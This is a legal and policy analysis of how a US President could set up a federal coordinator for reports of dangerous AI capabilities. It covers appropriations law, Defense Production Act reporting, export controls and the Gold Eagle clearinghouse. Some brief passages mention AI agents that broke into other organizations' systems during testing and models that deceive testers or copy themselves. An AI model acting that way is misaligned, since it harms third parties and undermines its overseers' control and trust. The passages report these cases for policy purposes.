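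If an agency ignores these requirements, nobody can be penalized for failing to answer the form. That has little effect on a voluntary reporting channel, which has no penalties, but it would undermine a compulsory one. The protection does not excuse a company from a duty imposed by statute.

### When the office needs a rule

The Administrative Procedure Act generally requires agencies to give notice and take public comment before issuing rules, but it exempts rules about an agency's own organization and procedures. The Commerce Department could therefore set up the coordinator and decide how staff rank reports and where they send each type without asking for public comment.

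The department needs a rule to bind outsiders. If the order told every developer to report within 72 hours of a worrying test result, the department would need a statute that let it impose that duty, and usually notice-and-comment rulemaking as well. Likewise, the Super Intelligence Force's instruction that companies disclose incidents immediately is only a request unless the Force can cite a legal power to require disclosure.

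Richards notes that nobody can challenge the President's own action under the Administrative Procedure Act. A company would instead sue the agency that carried out the order. It could also sue if the department called reporting voluntary but routinely punished companies that did not report, because courts can treat a policy that is binding in practice as a rule.

### Paying for the office

Since 1842, Congress has tried to limit spending on bodies it did not create. It first did so in reaction to a commission that President Tyler had appointed to investigate the New York customs house. The standard guide to the resulting rules is *Principles of Federal Appropriations Law* (2008), published by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress.

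The oldest surviving restrictions are in 31 U.S.C. 1346, which bars agencies from paying for a commission, council, board or similar group unless the law authorizes it. Officials have read this exception broadly. In 1909 the Attorney General decided that general authority was enough, in a case about experts hired to protect the scenery of Niagara Falls. He also found that the restriction does not cover groups made up entirely of federal employees working on matters within their job duties.

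An ordinary staff office inside Commerce should fall outside section 1346 if one official leads it and it does work the department is already authorized to do. The office's name does not determine whether the section applies. GAO cites three coffee inspectors for the Army who examined the coffee separately but counted as a group because they accepted or rejected it by majority vote. A coordinating office could count as a board for the same reason if representatives of five agencies voted on the severity of each report.

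Funding the office from several agencies' budgets is harder. Section 1346 lets agencies pay for interagency groups that serve a common interest, but since the late 1960s Congress has used its spending acts to bar agencies from jointly financing a board, council or similar group without specific approval in a statute. The wording can change from year to year, so a drafter has to check the current act.

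The Federal Executive Boards show how strictly GAO applies this ban. President Kennedy created these groups in 1961 to coordinate federal work outside Washington, and their member agencies shared the cost. The ban took away the agencies' authority to share costs, and GAO found no way to avoid that result. GAO held that the ban covered support in kind as well as cash, although agencies could still send people to meetings. Congress did not exempt the boards until 1996.

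GAO did allow one agency to pay the whole cost if it had a "primary interest" in the group's success. The coordinator could use this model, with Commerce paying for the office, CISA paying for the working group on cyber threats, and the other agencies only attending. The ban applies only to groups, so several agencies can share the cost of a project that benefits them all, such as a testing facility, unless one of them already has to do the work as part of its own mission. An order that made such testing Commerce's sole responsibility could therefore make it harder for other agencies to contribute.

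Under a separate limit in 31 U.S.C. 1347, an agency that has existed for more than a year cannot keep spending general funds without a specific appropriation or authorization from Congress. Senator Russell proposed the rule in 1944 so that bodies created by executive order would have to ask Congress for money. Renaming the agency does not restart the year if its main duties stay substantially the same, and another agency cannot use its own money to take over those duties.

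The Justice Department has exempted purely advisory bodies from this limit, but a coordinator would also receive reports for the government and decide who gets them. If a President set it up as a freestanding office, it would probably have one year to win Congress's support.

A unit inside an existing department is in a better position because it can draw on money that Congress gave the department for the same kind of work. CAISI has operated inside NIST since late 2023 without a statute of its own. But the one-year limit can still apply to such a unit. In 1982 the Justice Department applied it to a council under the US Information Agency because the council would carry out some of the agency's legal responsibilities. The safest course is to make the coordinator an ordinary office with ordinary staff and to request a named budget line within the first year.

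The Economy Act lets one agency buy services from another if the buyer has money available for the purpose and pays the actual cost, and if a private contractor could not do the work as conveniently or cheaply. The coordinator could use the act to pay an Energy Department laboratory to repeat a biological test. Agencies cannot use the act to avoid the ban on shared funding, which GAO applied in 1988 to a plan to buy fundraising services from an interagency body.

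None of these methods produces new money, because funds moved between agencies keep Congress's original limits on what they can be spent on and when. Order 14409 has the same weakness. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Treasury did not specifically request 2027 funds to run the clearinghouse.

### What a promise in an order is worth

Executive orders usually end with a clause saying that they give nobody a right to enforce them in court. This matters much more to a company that relies on an order's promise of protection than to one that only wants to know where to send a report. For example, a developer might hand over its full test results because the order limits how the government may use them. If the Bureau of Industry and Security uses those results a year later to restrict the developer's exports, the developer can complain to the White House, which may tell the bureau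 to stop. But the developer cannot ask a court to enforce the order, and the President can withdraw the limits on use at any time.

Leaving out the clause would not solve the problem, because Congress normally decides who can sue under federal law, and courts seldom let private parties enforce an order that manages the executive branch. An agency can make a firmer promise by putting the restriction in a regulation, since courts generally hold agencies to their own regulations until the agencies properly change them. A regulation would also provide the support that OMB requires for a promise of confidentiality. It would take longer to issue than an order and still could not override a statute.

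### The strongest order a President could sign

The first ten clauses below make up the strongest order existing law would plausibly support. The last three are outside presidential power. "Secure" means a court would be unlikely to block the clause, though the next President could still revoke it.

| Clause | What the President would order | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Assignment | The Commerce Secretary names a coordinator, and CAISI assesses reports | Secure | Relies on existing powers and binds only officials |
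| 2. Cooperation | CISA, the NSA and the energy and health departments name contacts and acknowledge urgent reports within 24 hours | Secure | The President can direct executive agencies |
| 3. Channel | An open invitation within 30 days, then a standard form once OMB approves it | Secure | Follows the paperwork rules |
| 4. Handling | Staff label, limit and forward reports under existing secrecy laws | Secure | Claims no new exemption |
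| 5. Money | Commerce pays for the office, buys tests under the Economy Act and requests a budget line | Secure | One agency pays, from funds that cover the work |
| 6. Federal working groups | Lead agencies run and pay for groups of federal employees | Secure | Avoids shared funding and the advisory committee rules |
| 7. Groups with companies | Companies join the working groups and help write recommendations | Contestable | The Federal Advisory Committee Act may apply |
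| 8. Use restriction | Agencies do not use a report against whoever made it, where the law leaves them a choice | Contestable | Some statutes may leave no choice, and nobody can enforce the promise |
| 9. Contractor reports | Companies that sell AI models to the government must report those models' dual-use capabilities | Contestable | Depends on the President's power over purchasing |
| 10. General reporting duty | Commerce requires reports from developers under Section 705 | Contestable | Depends on how far that statute reaches |
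| 11. Duty without a statute | All developers must report because the President says so | Beyond presidential power | Makes new law for private parties |
| 12. Legal immunity | Nobody can sue a company over its report, and no employer can dismiss someone for making one | Beyond presidential power | Would change rights under federal and state law |
| 13. Guaranteed money | Agencies pay into a shared fund for an interagency board, or the office gets a permanent budget | Beyond presidential power | Only Congress can approve either |

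Clause 9 relies on the Federal Property and Administrative Services Act, which lets the President set purchasing policies that promote economy and efficiency. *The White House*, a survey of presidential powers over AI by the Center for American Progress, a think tank, describes how earlier administrations used the act. One rule required contractors to disclose known violations of federal criminal law, which is a useful precedent for a reporting duty. But challengers won injunctions against President Biden's vaccine-or-test requirement for contractors and his increase in their minimum wage.

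The Center for American Progress argues that the reasoning in those cases would not block rules on how contractors use AI to manage their workers. Capability reports raise a different issue, which is how closely the reporting duty relates to what the government buys. A duty limited to models the government buys has a good chance of surviving in court, because an agency has an obvious interest in knowing what those models can do. A duty covering every model the company builds, including those it has never offered for sale, has a much weaker connection to purchasing. But the limited duty would miss many of the most important reports, because developers often discover a capability before release. A company could also avoid the duty by giving up its government contracts.

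Clause 8 is worth including despite its limits, because the President can tell agencies how to use their discretion and most enforcement decisions involve some. The order should describe the restriction as an instruction to officials and avoid words such as "immunity" or "guarantee", which could lead a company to share more than its lawyers would otherwise allow. It should also direct the Commerce Secretary to start work on a matching regulation.

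The drafter should also keep the clauses open to legal challenge separate from the secure ones. The order creating the coordinator should include a severability clause, which Order 14409 lacks, stating that the rest of the order survives if a court strikes down part of it. Commerce should open the voluntary channel before it imposes any duty, so that a lawsuit over clause 9 or 10 would not delay the first reports.

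## Requiring reports under statutes already in force

President Biden tried a version of clause 10, the general reporting duty, from 2023 to 2025. It led to one round of company reports and a draft rule. President Trump then revoked the order that created the duty, apparently before any court had ruled on it. The statute Biden relied on is still in force, but it expires on December 11, 2026 unless Congress renews it. Laws on exports, emergencies and federal contracts also let the government demand some information, but each applies only to certain people and purposes.

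### The reporting duty from 2023 to 2025

Biden's Order 14110 told the Commerce Secretary to require regular reports from companies that were developing dual-use foundation models or planned to. Commerce's notice in the Federal Register (2024) sets out what the companies had to cover:

- their current and planned training of such models, and how they protected it from attack;
- who held the models' weights (the numbers a model learns in training, which a thief would need to run a copy) and how they secured them;
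- the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to get dangerous behavior out of a model, and any safety measures the company had taken.

Anyone with a very large computing cluster, including individuals, also had to report its location and computing power.

On January 26, 2024, two days before the order's 90-day deadline, the Bureau of Industry and Security sent a compulsory survey to the developers it had identified. *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act* (Boak, 2024) reported that companies had committed to certain categories of safety tests but did not yet have to follow a common standard. That would have made the first reports hard to compare. The answers were confidential, so outsiders do not know whether any company reported a dangerous capability.

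The order called for continuing reports, but a survey collects answers only once. In September 2024 the bureau proposed a rule that would require quarterly reports covering the past three months and plans for the next six. According to Akin's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters* (2024), the rule would apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and to clusters with very fast internal connections that could perform 10²⁰ operations a second. Running at full theoretical speed, a cluster of exactly that size would take about 12 days to train a model that reached the threshold. Only the largest developers and computing companies worked at that scale in 2024.

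Companies would also have to answer the bureau's follow-up questions, as the law firm Steptoe explained in *BIS Proposes New Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models and Computing Clusters*. The bureau wanted test results on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, a model's ability to copy itself, and its use of software tools to influence real or virtual events. A company that fell below the thresholds would have to keep filing until it had confirmed seven times that nothing had changed, which would take nearly two years.

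These topics match what a coordinator would want to know, but the schedule is too slow for urgent findings. A developer that discovered a cyber capability in the first week of January could wait until after the end of March to report it. The thresholds also drew objections, including from Omaar (2024) in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, written for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank. The amount of computing is easy to measure but is only a rough guide to danger. A specialized tool for designing viruses could be dangerous and still fall far below 10²⁶ operations.

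The rule never took effect. Public comments closed on October 11, 2024, and the copy that the policy tracker AGORA collected that November was still a proposal (*Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models*, 2024). Trump revoked Order 14110 in January 2025. Commerce appears to have neither finalized the rule nor formally withdrawn it, but the lack of a withdrawal matters little because a proposed rule binds nobody. To revive the rule, Commerce would probably have to start again, since the proposal's stated purpose was to carry out the revoked order.

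Trump's revocation removed the instruction to collect AI reports but not the bureau's authority to run industry surveys, which comes from an older order, Executive Order 13603. The bureau still uses that authority. In November 2026, it and the Pentagon announced a survey of about 500 manufacturers on the obstacles to 3D printing in defense production, according to Newsroom America. Commerce could therefore send AI developers another compulsory survey without a new order from the President.

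### What Section 705 lets the President demand

The Defense Production Act is a 1950 law that lets the President direct and subsidize production for national defense. Section 705 of the Act, which the U.S. Code titles *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel*, lets him require "any person" to provide information, file reports, keep records, open their premises to inspection or testify under oath. He can do this "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", as long as he judges the demand "necessary or appropriate" to enforce or administer the Act. In 2003 Congress added that the power includes collecting information for studies of whether American industry can support the national defense.

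The President must also issue regulations that allow an inquiry only after a responsible official has defined its scope and purpose, and the government has made sure that no federal agency already holds adequate data. The second condition has become more relevant since 2024 because CAISI now tests many frontier models, so Commerce would have to explain why it also needs the developers' own results. That should be easy to explain for a model still in training, because no agency has seen it.

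Anyone who willfully fails to report faces a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The general federal sentencing law can raise the maximum fine for an organization to $200,000, which is still very little for a frontier developer. The risk of prosecution for individual executives is probably a stronger deterrent. The government can also ask a court to order compliance, and a company that defied the order would be in contempt.

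If a company asks for confidential treatment, officials may not publish or disclose its information unless the President finds that withholding it would harm the national defense. An official who willfully breaks this rule faces the same penalties as a company that fails to report. The rule gives Commerce the statutory support that OMB looks for when an agency's form promises confidentiality.

Section 705 does not specify whether giving a report to another agency counts as disclosing it. A 1953 amendment, repealed in 1992, barred officials from sharing records from wartime price controls with most other agencies. Because Congress wrote an explicit ban for those records, the ordinary rule probably allows sharing within government. But an inference from repealed text is not very secure, so a new regulation should name the agencies that will receive reports. The confidentiality rule covers only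 disclosure, so it would not stop the bureau from using a report to regulate the company that filed it.

A compulsory report may come with legal protection that an executive order cannot give to a voluntary one. Section 707 of the Defense Production Act protects people from damages and penalties for actions that result from complying with a rule or order under the act. Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders* calls this protection a critical part of the system for priority defense contracts. A developer might therefore prefer a formal demand for a report to a voluntary request.

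### The dispute over continuing AI reports

The bureau's surveys normally cover topics such as supply, cost and production capacity, but a capability report covers what a model could do in the wrong hands. A developer could argue that requiring such reports is safety regulation and has little to do with defense production. When Congress wrote in 2003 of the "capabilities" of American industry, it presumably meant what industry can make. The developer could add that a study ends, whereas the 2024 rule would have continued indefinitely. O'Brien and colleagues had the same concern.

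In *The Defense Production Act*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) argues that administrations of both parties have used the act to subsidize favored industries by continually expanding the definition of national defense. Grabow mainly objects to subsidies, but a judge who shared this view would be wary of extending the act to AI safety.

Commerce argued in the 2024 proposal that makers of military equipment, intelligence devices and cybersecurity software already use AI, so the government needs to know which models are available to them and whether those models are reliable and secure. It justified asking for the results of dangerous-capability tests by arguing that the government must also prepare the defense industry for enemies who use AI to develop weapons.

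Commerce has the better case on how long the duty can last. Section 705 expressly mentions reports and record-keeping and allows the President to require them by regulation, which usually creates a lasting obligation. The word "includes" in the 2003 amendment also makes industry studies only one of the permitted uses.

How well a report fits the act's purpose depends on what it covers. The act's definition of national defense includes homeland security and critical infrastructure protection, so a report about a model that can attack the electricity grid fits fairly well. A report about a model that helps beginners make a virus would rely more on the homeland security part of the definition. A report about deception by a model with no military customers would be the hardest to justify.

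A cautious drafter would use Section 705 to survey named developers, explain how each group of questions serves the national defense, and ask for prompt updates when an answer changes. Such a survey would probably survive a lawsuit, but a permanent duty on everyone to report any dangerous capability within 24 hours would be much more vulnerable.

### How recent Supreme Court rulings affect Section 705

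In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court ended the practice of courts accepting an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. Judges would now decide for themselves whether AI reports help to administer the Defense Production Act. But the Court also recognized that Congress can leave a choice to officials, for example by using the word "appropriate". Section 705 contains that word and adds "in his discretion", so *Loper Bright* weakens the government's position less here than it would under most statutes.

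*West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) is a greater risk. The Court held that an agency needs clear permission from Congress before it claims power over a question of vast economic and political significance. Developers would argue that federal oversight of frontier AI is such a question. The government would reply that it is only collecting information, and that companies remain free to build and release what they like. That reply would be convincing for a survey, but less so if officials began using the reports to decide which models companies could release.

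In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act does not allow the President to impose tariffs. The act lets him "regulate" imports but never mentions tariffs. Most of the justices were evidently willing to read a broad national-security statute narrowly. A reporting requirement under Section 705 would be easier to defend because that section explicitly mentions reports.

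Another ruling, *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), gave defendants the right to a jury trial when the Securities and Exchange Commission seeks civil fines for fraud. It has little effect on Section 705, whose penalties already require a criminal conviction.

### The expiry date of December 11, 2026

Congress has always given the Defense Production Act an expiry date. The latest extension, in a stopgap spending law printed in the Congressional Record (2026), moved that date from September 30 to December 11, 2026. Large majorities in both chambers passed the law, and Trump signed it on September 2, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*.

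The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes a pending House bill that would renew the act for longer, to September 2031. The bill would also change the definition of national defense to emphasize public health events, which would strengthen the case for requiring reports on biological capabilities. A House committee approved the bill 41–0 in April, but nobody had introduced a Senate version by mid-August.

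Congress will probably renew the act eventually. Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, counts at least 53 renewals since 1950 and at least two lapses in the last 40 years. Those two ran from October 1990 to August 1991 and from October to November 2025. A coordinator that relied on Section 705 should plan for occasional lapses.

It is unclear whether the government could still demand reports during a lapse in the act. Under its own wording, Section 705 continues for two years after the act ends. But Congress exempted only a few sections from the expiry date, and the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) lists Section 707, the liability shield, among them but not Section 705. The government would argue that the two-year extension would have no effect if the power ended with the rest of the act. A company would answer that Congress chose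 which sections to exempt and left out Section 705. Either way, courts could still punish a company for failing to report before the lapse.

A separate law, the U.S. Code's *Data collection authority of President*, gives the President a similar power to collect information needed to carry out certain chapters of military law on the defense industry. This power does not depend on renewal of the Defense Production Act. Because it is tied more closely to military production, it is a useful backup for questions about models that the armed forces use, but a poor basis for a general reporting duty.

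Agencies generally cannot use money from the stopgap law to start an activity that had no funding in 2026. Adding AI questions to the bureau's existing survey program should therefore be easier to defend than launching a new reporting program before Congress passes a full budget.

### Export controls and the Fable 5 letter

Commerce can also pressure developers through export controls. On June 12, 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed a letter telling Anthropic that it needed a license before exporting or transferring its Mythos and Fable models. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the requirement covered access by any foreign person anywhere in the world, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic responded by turning off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all users.

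The letter used the "is informed" procedure, which lets the Bureau of Industry and Security tell one company privately that it needs a license. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) reports that the bureau apparently acted on another company's tip that foreign adversaries might get around the models' limits on finding software vulnerabilities. If so, an informal capability report led directly to the restriction.

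Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau, later told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to, according to S&P Global (2026). Under the 2024 proposal, CISA would have tried to verify such a tip first.

The legal basis for the restriction was weak. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that Commerce cited a regulation about military-intelligence users in particular countries, including Russia and China, but applied the restriction to all foreign nationals. Commerce also cited a statute that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Neither the regulation nor the statute establishes that using a model over the internet counts as exporting it.

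Export rules treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. But a Fable user sees only the model's answers, not its weights or source code. The bureau had previously treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules, and in 2016 it decided that potential access to technology alone was not a release. Commerce could reply that a rival can use a model's answers to train a copy (distillation), but the rules offer little support for that argument. They do not treat giving a foreigner in the United States a finished program as an export, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct source code from one.

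The company Legion Legaltech sued over the restriction on June 23. Commerce first allowed Anthropic to release the models to specific trusted partners. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reported that Commerce then withdrew the controls after a security review with Anthropic. The episode lasted only weeks, and the withdrawal removed the main reason for a court to decide whether access is an export.

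The bureau can also use export law to collect information. It can demand records it needs for enforcement from people subject to the controls, and it can make a license conditional on regular reports. Willful violations can bring up to 20 years in prison, compared with one year under Section 705. Developers that employ foreign nationals could come under these rules before releasing a model, because giving those employees access to the weights probably counts as an export.

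But the bureau would first need to control the weights. A Biden-era rule would have put advanced model weights on the control list, but the Trump administration rescinded it in May 2025. The bureau would have to write a new rule or send more individual letters, and it can send a letter only about a model it already knows to be dangerous. The Fable 5 case also gives developers a reason to fear what may follow a report.

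### Emergency economic powers

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act applies after the President declares a national emergency over a threat from abroad. The President can then block or regulate many transactions in which a foreigner has an interest, and require any person to report on them.

The Biden administration tried to use this power for AI. In January 2024 Commerce had a draft rule, which Boak mentions, that would have required American cloud companies to report foreign customers who used their servers to train powerful models that could help with cyberattacks. Commerce does not appear to have finalized that rule either.

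Such a rule could alert a coordinator to dangerous models that foreign developers build on American computers. It would not cover an American company that discovers a capability while testing its own model in the United States, because no foreign transaction is involved. Harvard Law Review also notes that the act bars controls on "informational materials", which may include AI models and their answers. Executive Order 13873, an existing emergency order on information technology, offers little help because its purpose is to control imports from foreign adversaries.

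### Conditions in contracts and grants

A President who does not want to impose the government-wide purchasing rule in clause 9 can let individual agencies write reporting duties into their own contracts with developers. An agency can then withhold payment or end the contract if the developer does not comply, and the developer can pass the duty on to subcontractors, including outside evaluators. This approach could now cover most leading developers, because Trump directed security agencies in June 2026 to work with industry to make the most advanced models widely available to their staff, according to the Congressional Research Service.

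An agency's power to choose its suppliers does not allow it to punish a company in other ways. The Brennan Center describes how the Defense Department designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" in February 2026, after the company refused to drop contract terms that limited the use of its Claude models for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. A federal judge found the designation an unconstitutional abuse of executive power. An agency could probably refuse to buy from a developer that would not report dual-use capabilities, but a court would probably block it from blacklisting that developer across the economy.

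Federal funders could extend the reporting duty to universities through research grants. They have for years required biology laboratories to report certain experiments with dual-use results, and they could write similar terms for AI research. As with grants to "sanctuary" cities, the funder would need authority from Congress to impose this condition.

### Which reporters these laws reach

| Law | Developers | Contracted evaluators | Employees | Independent researchers |
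|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 705 | Yes, if the information serves the act's defense purposes | Yes, on the same condition | Yes, by subpoena | By subpoena; a general duty is doubtful |
| Export controls | If they export a controlled model or share it with foreign staff | If they handle a controlled model | Rarely | Rarely |
| Emergency economic powers | Only about transactions with a foreign interest | Same limit | Same limit | Same limit |
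| Contracts and grants | If they sell to the government | If the contract passes the duty on | Through their employer | If they or their university take federal money |

Independent researchers are the hardest group to cover. Suppose the academics in O'Brien and colleagues' second case, who discover that a tool for designing viruses is dangerous, have no federal grant. Section 705 applies to "any person", which includes individuals, so Commerce could subpoena the researchers if it heard about their work and could show that it needed the results for the purposes of the act. A court could enforce the subpoena in any district where the researchers live, do business or happen to be. The subpoena power would largely not extend to researchers abroad.

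Requiring researchers to report discoveries without being asked is much harder. Commerce could issue a regulation that applied to anyone who discovers a dual-use capability, but it would have to explain why it needs information from academics with no part in defense production. Prosecutors would have to prove that a researcher had willfully failed to report, which would be difficult if the researcher had never heard of the rule. Biden's order covered individuals only if they had a large computing cluster.

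A researcher might also have a constitutional reason to refuse. Testing a model sometimes involves breaking its terms of use or getting around its security, which can expose the tester to criminal charges. An individual, unlike a company, can invoke the Fifth Amendment right against self-incrimination. Section 705 once gave immunity to people who had to testify despite claiming that right, but Congress removed that provision in 1970. Prosecutors would now have to seek immunity for the researcher under the general federal law.

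Existing law is therefore useful mainly for getting details from US-based researchers the government has already identified. A coordinator would have to persuade other researchers to report voluntarily.

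## What the June 2026 executive order has produced

President Trump relied on persuasion with developers as well. Executive Order 14409, signed on June 2, 2026, requires no company to report anything. It created two voluntary arrangements, one for software flaws and one for early access to powerful models. Neither is a coordinator, but together they are the best available evidence of what a President can set up in this field without Congress.

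### The clearinghouse and the access framework

Trump gave the Treasury Secretary 30 days to form a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, working with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure. The Secretary had to consult the National Cyber Director, the NSA and CISA. Under the text in the Federal Register, the clearinghouse coordinates searches for flaws so that several organizations do not scan the same code. It also confirms that reported flaws are real, decides which repairs are most urgent and helps distribute patches.

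The second arrangement, due within 60 days, is for models with advanced cyber abilities, which the order calls covered frontier models. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building qualifies. If it does, the developer can give agencies access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners", such as infrastructure companies, and can work with the agencies to choose those partners. The access period ends with this release to partners, although some news reports say it runs until the later public release. Thirty days is a maximum, so a developer that offered three days would still be within the order's terms.

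The Treasury, the NSA and CISA design the classified tests, but the NSA's director decides which models are covered after consulting the National Cyber Director, the President's science adviser and the director of CISA. The wording leaves some doubt about whether the NSA's director rules on each model or only sets the threshold. The Commerce Department has a consulting role through the head of NIST, but the order doesn't mention CAISI, which already had testing agreements with developers.

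### Software flaws and model capabilities

Patching a software flaw does not remove the dual-use capability of the model that found it. If a model found 500 flaws in hospital software, the clearinghouse could help repair them all without establishing how much expert help the model needed or whether a beginner could have found them with the model's help. A coordinator would start with those questions. It would still want to see the clearinghouse's totals, because a sudden rise in reports could mean that some model has improved.

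The access framework comes closer to a coordinator's work because agencies can test the model itself. But the tests cover only cyber abilities. A model that helps a beginner make a biological virus, or one that deceives its testers, could score low on them and never count as covered. The order gives the health and energy departments no named role. The Congressional Research Service sees this focus on cyber abilities as part of a broader shift since Biden's order, from making AI systems behave as intended to protecting systems from attack.

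| | Clearinghouse | Access framework | Proposed coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the government receives | Reports of flaws in software | Access to a model | Reports of what a model can do |
| Subjects | Cybersecurity | Cybersecurity | Also biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, and loss of control |
| Who contributes | Companies and others who find flaws | Developers | Developers, employees, evaluators and independent researchers |
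| When | After someone finds a flaw | Up to 30 days before release to partners | When someone discovers the capability, even during training |
| Who acts | Software makers and the operators who install patches | The NSA, the Treasury, CISA and chosen partners | The defender agency for the field |

Last summer, OpenAI and Anthropic both confirmed that their AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, had broken into other organizations' systems during testing, according to Gao (2026), in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. The clearinghouse could take a report of the flaws that the agents used, but neither arrangement gave the companies a place to report that a model had attacked a system nobody told it to attack.

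### Gold Eagle's launch and operation

The White House (2026) announced the clearinghouse, named Gold Eagle, on July 14. That was 42 days after Trump signed the order and 12 days after the deadline. According to the announcement, Gold Eagle had already begun to receive vulnerabilities and rank them by urgency. The White House described the private partners only as open-source software partners and critical infrastructure companies. In *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026), SC Media expected Anthropic to take part because the company had promised officials early access to some of its threat information.

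It was unclear at first who ran Gold Eagle. SC Media noted that the administration had not said which agency would oversee daily operations. The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities* placed it in the Treasury, with other agencies in support. FDD (2026), a national security think tank, described it as a joint operation of the Treasury, Homeland Security and Defense departments. In early September, the law firm Wiley's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026) still listed the Treasury, CISA and the Defense Department as joint managers.

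CISA has handled much of the public-facing work. In August, CISA and the Treasury released the software for processing reports, according to *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* (Jamison, 2026). CISA also published the guidance on using the software.

Much of the system is older than the order. The law firm K&L Gates explains in *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) that Gold Eagle collects reports of flaws found with AI and sends selected ones to VINCE, a platform run by Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. Since 2020, people who find a flaw have been able to discuss it privately with the software's maker on VINCE, and they can sometimes report it anonymously. CISA, which already used VINCE for its own disclosure program, tells people to keep reporting flaws found by traditional means directly to VINCE. Companies still report active attacks through separate channels.

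### How Gold Eagle protects what companies send

Two weeks after the launch, K&L Gates found no official guidance on what confidentiality rules applied to information sent to Gold Eagle. Still, software makers have less reason to fear that the Software Engineering Institute will exploit their secrets, because it is a federally funded research center, which must avoid conflicts of interest and generally cannot compete with private companies.

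Under that status, the institute must fully disclose its affairs to its sponsor, the Defense Department. K&L Gates warns that this may conflict with what companies expect when they submit something in confidence. The Treasury can also assign work to another department's research center only under limited conditions, and it is unclear which legal arrangement the Treasury used.

The main legal protection comes from the 2015 information-sharing act, which shields companies from lawsuits over the cyber threat information they share, but only if they meet the act's conditions. K&L Gates cautions companies not to assume that a report sent through a university's platform counts as sharing with the federal government. Wiley suggests that the contracts governing participation in Gold Eagle could fill some of the gaps.

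Congress has also let the act lapse several times since September 2025. A stopgap law keeps its protections in place until December 11, 2026, according to *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (DiMolfetta, 2026). Banks, utilities and other industries want Congress to extend the protections through 2035.

### Criticism of Gold Eagle, and the replies

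One complaint is that Gold Eagle duplicates what CISA already had. The Stack's *Gold Eagle* called it "CISA with some extra bits". CISA, quoted in GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense*, responds that Gold Eagle supplements existing efforts and helps VINCE handle more reports. The overlap looks more like a strength than a weakness, because companies and researchers already knew VINCE, and a new platform would have taken longer to build and to earn their trust.

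A more serious doubt is whether anyone will repair the flaws. Hsiao (2026) reported in *White House bets on AI clearinghouse to close gap* that analysts were asking this as soon as Gold Eagle launched. Gold Eagle can coordinate repairs but cannot order a company to make them. FDD points out that organizations now find flaws faster than they can verify and patch them, so a clearinghouse that only sped up discovery would add to the backlog.

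Supporters reply that Gold Eagle can show overstretched organizations which flaws to fix first. CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, called for "ruthless prioritization" at a security conference in August. Bob Costello, a former chief information officer of CISA, told GovCIO Media & Research that shared information would be especially valuable to small operators such as local governments. The experts Geller (2026) consulted for *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* considered the government's promises overblown but thought the program could help organizations prioritize repairs.

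The launch announcement gives no figures for reports received or flaws fixed, so it is evidence that Gold Eagle opened but not that it has made anyone safer.

The criticism most relevant to a coordinator is that companies may be unwilling to share. Shane Barney, a former federal security chief, told GovCIO Media & Research that companies might hold back flaws, especially ones without a fix, because they had seen little detail about how the government would protect them. This worry would probably be stronger for capability reports, because they concern a company's own product, while the flaws an AI company finds are often in somebody else's software.

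Gold Eagle also has no clear source of long-term funding. The White House says it runs on existing authorities and resources, and the Treasury made no specific request for 2027 funds. The Congressional Research Service found it unclear how agencies would pay for the wider cybersecurity services that Trump promised to states and local authorities. Trump asked his budget office to look for existing grant programs that could support AI tools for detecting vulnerabilities, but this would redirect money Congress had already provided.

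### The unpublished framework

In July the Congressional Research Service noted that the order does not define "covered frontier model", the term on which the whole access framework depends. It was also unclear which organizations would build the tests, and with what resources.

The administration announced on August 3 that the framework was complete, two days after the 60-day deadline, which fell on a Saturday. Wang (2026) reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that officials did not publish the document, describe the tests or say when companies would start using it. They also would not say who had seen it, according to Constantin (2026) in *The White House says its AI framework is done*.

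More than ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, reviewed the framework at the White House the next day. Gao reports that officials shared the details only with the companies present. The participants were still discussing whether they needed another meeting, so the framework may have been less final than the announcement suggested.

There are good reasons to keep the tests secret. Developers could tune a model to score just below a published threshold, and the test questions might reveal what the NSA knows about attack methods. Officials have less reason to hide how a developer applies, how long a review takes or who can see the results, and an unclassified summary could cover all three.

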